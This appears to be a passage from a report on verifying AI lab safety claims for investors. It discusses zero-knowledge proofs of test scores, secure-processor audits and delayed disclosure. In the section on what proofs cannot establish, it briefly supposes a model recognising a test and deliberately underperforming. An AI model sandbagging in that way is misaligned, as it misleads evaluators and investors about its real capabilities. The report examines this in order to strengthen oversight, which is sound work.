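Some secrets lose their value fairly quickly, so a lab could announce a problem at once and release the details later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, gives software makers 90 days to fix each flaw it reports. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the update. Since 2025, the team has also announced which product is affected and when the deadline expires, usually about a week after reporting the flaw.

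Delaying disclosure can also protect information other than flaws. The Federal Reserve waits about two years before naming the banks that borrow from its discount window, a source of short-term emergency loans. By then the news is unlikely to start a bank run, but the public can still check whom the central bank helped. A lab and its investors might agree to delay the details of a new test method by about a year.

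If the lab discloses the details only once it considers a flaw fixed, it controls the date, and the details of a flaw it never fully fixes will stay secret. The agreement therefore needs a final deadline, with an exception for details that are still dangerous to disclose.

A long delay can also outlast an investor's right to sue. US investors must bring a claim over a misleading prospectus within three years of the offering, and a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 within five years of the violation. If a lab published its incident reports after four years, investors could no longer use them to bring a claim over its prospectus. With a shorter delay, knowing that the reports will be published should make the lab more careful about what it tells investors today.

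### Proving a test score without revealing the model

If a lab tells investors that its model scored 3% on a test of dangerous knowledge, they have to trust that the lab tested the model it named and reported the score correctly. A zero-knowledge proof can establish both without revealing the model's weights.

The lab first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that would change if the lab altered any weight. Nobody can work out the weights from it. The lab then runs the test and encodes a record of the calculation so that one false step spoils a large part of it. A checker looks at a small number of random places in the record. If a false step spoiled half the record, the chance that 100 independent checks would all miss it is 1 in 2^100, which is practically zero. The lab also adds random numbers that hide the weights in the places the checker sees. Real systems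 are more complicated, but this is roughly why a checker can verify a proof quickly even though the lab needs a lot of computing power to make it.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first complete demonstration of such proofs for test results on many types of model. The models were tiny by current standards. One recognized handwritten digits, and another was a small GPT-2-style language model that needed a separate proof for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced.

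South and colleagues also examined how much of the result to publish. If a lab publishes every answer, readers can check whether the model did poorly on one kind of question despite a good average, but a rival can use the answers to train a copy of the model. The lab can instead prove only the overall score, which takes more computing power.

Proofs have now been tested on much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that one Nvidia H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens a second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of chip time, compared with 14.3 hours for the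 only earlier proof for this model. That is still 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model normally. Anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The lab must also prepare each model, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

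At those speeds, one chip could prove the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions in about 78 minutes, if each question filled a 1,024-token request. Checking them all would take around 2.4 hours, and an investor could easily pay for that.

But many safety tests don't fit this format. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that a FlashProve proof covers 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the token that follows. One token is enough for a multiple-choice answer, but a model in a cyberattack test may work for hours and write far more text. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices models usually make when picking the next word. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress" and, according to Pogorelec, doesn't promise that its paper, formal proofs and running code all match.

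Song (2026), an independent researcher, raises another objection in *FlashProve-Next*, a competing design. Systems like FlashProve prove the answers of a version of the model rewritten to calculate in whole numbers, but customers use a different version. In the figures that Solberg cites, FlashProve's version and the standard model preferred different next tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Investors would have to trust that the model on sale scores about the same as the version used in the proof.

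Other designs avoid some of these limits but give up something else:

- Solberg's Sable proves whole replies, including the random choices. A 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters costs about 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would give away the weights, so a lab with secret weights can't use it.
- Song's design checks random samples of the calculation that customers actually get. Its default settings would let a provider skip almost half the work without detection, and Song's proofs of complete replies with secret weights used models of at most 4 billion parameters.
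- *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method then available for a 7-billion-parameter model, with weaker guarantees.

### Running the test in a sealed processor

A lab can also run the test on a secure processor, which has a sealed section that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor signs a certificate that identifies the code it ran.

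*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for a lab and an auditor who don't trust each other. The lab sends its encrypted weights into the processor's sealed section, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and the program that marks the answers. The processor runs the test and publishes the score with fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. The lab never sees the questions, so they stay out of its training data.

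The prototype was small and slow. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Schnabl and colleagues had to compress to fit. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version in a less constrained set-up. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. At 1.84 tokens a second, the 500-question test would take more than three days, though it would cost only about $30.

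Most of this overhead arose because the prototype ran on general-purpose processors. Newer graphics chips have a secure mode, and Song cites measurements in which an H100 in that mode lost between 2.9% and 15.4% of its speed. A sealed processor is therefore likely to add far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. The labs are also becoming familiar with the technology. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing secure hardware to keep customers' prompts private.

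The disadvantage is that everyone must trust the company that makes or runs the hardware, and researchers have found several ways to attack such chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which certificate to believe. But each chip then holds the secret weights, so an attacker needs to break only one to steal them. Miller also reports that OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three providers after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using those secrets. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only on secure hardware.

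### What no proof can establish

Both methods prove that a calculation took place as described, but not that the test was the right one. South and colleagues call the choice of test data critical. A lab that wants a low score for dangerous knowledge could ask badly designed questions or give the model no tools, and the proof of the low score would still be valid. It would also be valid if the model recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

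A lab could test ten versions of the model and publish only the most reassuring proof. Investors can make this harder by having their expert choose the questions after the lab has published the model's fingerprint. The lab can then prove that a sample of later replies to customers came from the same model. Constantin notes that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one the lab serves.

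Incidents are a bigger problem because an incident log is not the result of a calculation, so no proof can show that employees recorded everything that went wrong. But publishing a fingerprint of the log every month is an easy way for the lab to protect it against later tampering. If the lab then deletes an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint, and an auditor who compares the two will notice.

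### How the options compare

The entries are judgements, except for the computing costs, which were measured. All entries assume that the lab cooperates. The last row shows an auditor's attestation for comparison.

| Method | Risk of a damaging leak | Cost | Depth of evidence | Use to a small investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed by investors | Low, since only a few people see the evidence | Perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars | High, if the lab allows wide access | Little, unless the funds share the conclusions |
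| Reading room | Low for documents, higher for simple facts and ideas | Low for the lab, but slow for readers | Moderate, and poor without expertise | Almost none |
| Access by level | Moderate, mainly among the large investors | Low | High for directors, low for most others | A short summary |
| Standard figures | Very low | Low, once the lab keeps a good log | Low | High, if all labs use the same definitions |
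| Delayed release | Low, if the flaw is really fixed | Low | High, but late | Moderate, since specialists can explain the details publicly |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very low | 70 to 95 times normal computing for FlashProve | Exact, but only for the test it covers | Some, if an expert explains what the test means |
| Sealed processor | Low, unless someone breaks the chip | From a few per cent extra on secure graphics chips to 48 times in the 2025 prototype | Exact for that test, if the hardware is sound | Some, if an expert explains what the test means |
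| Auditor's attestation | Low | $300,000 or more | Moderate to high, depending on access | Moderate, through the summary |
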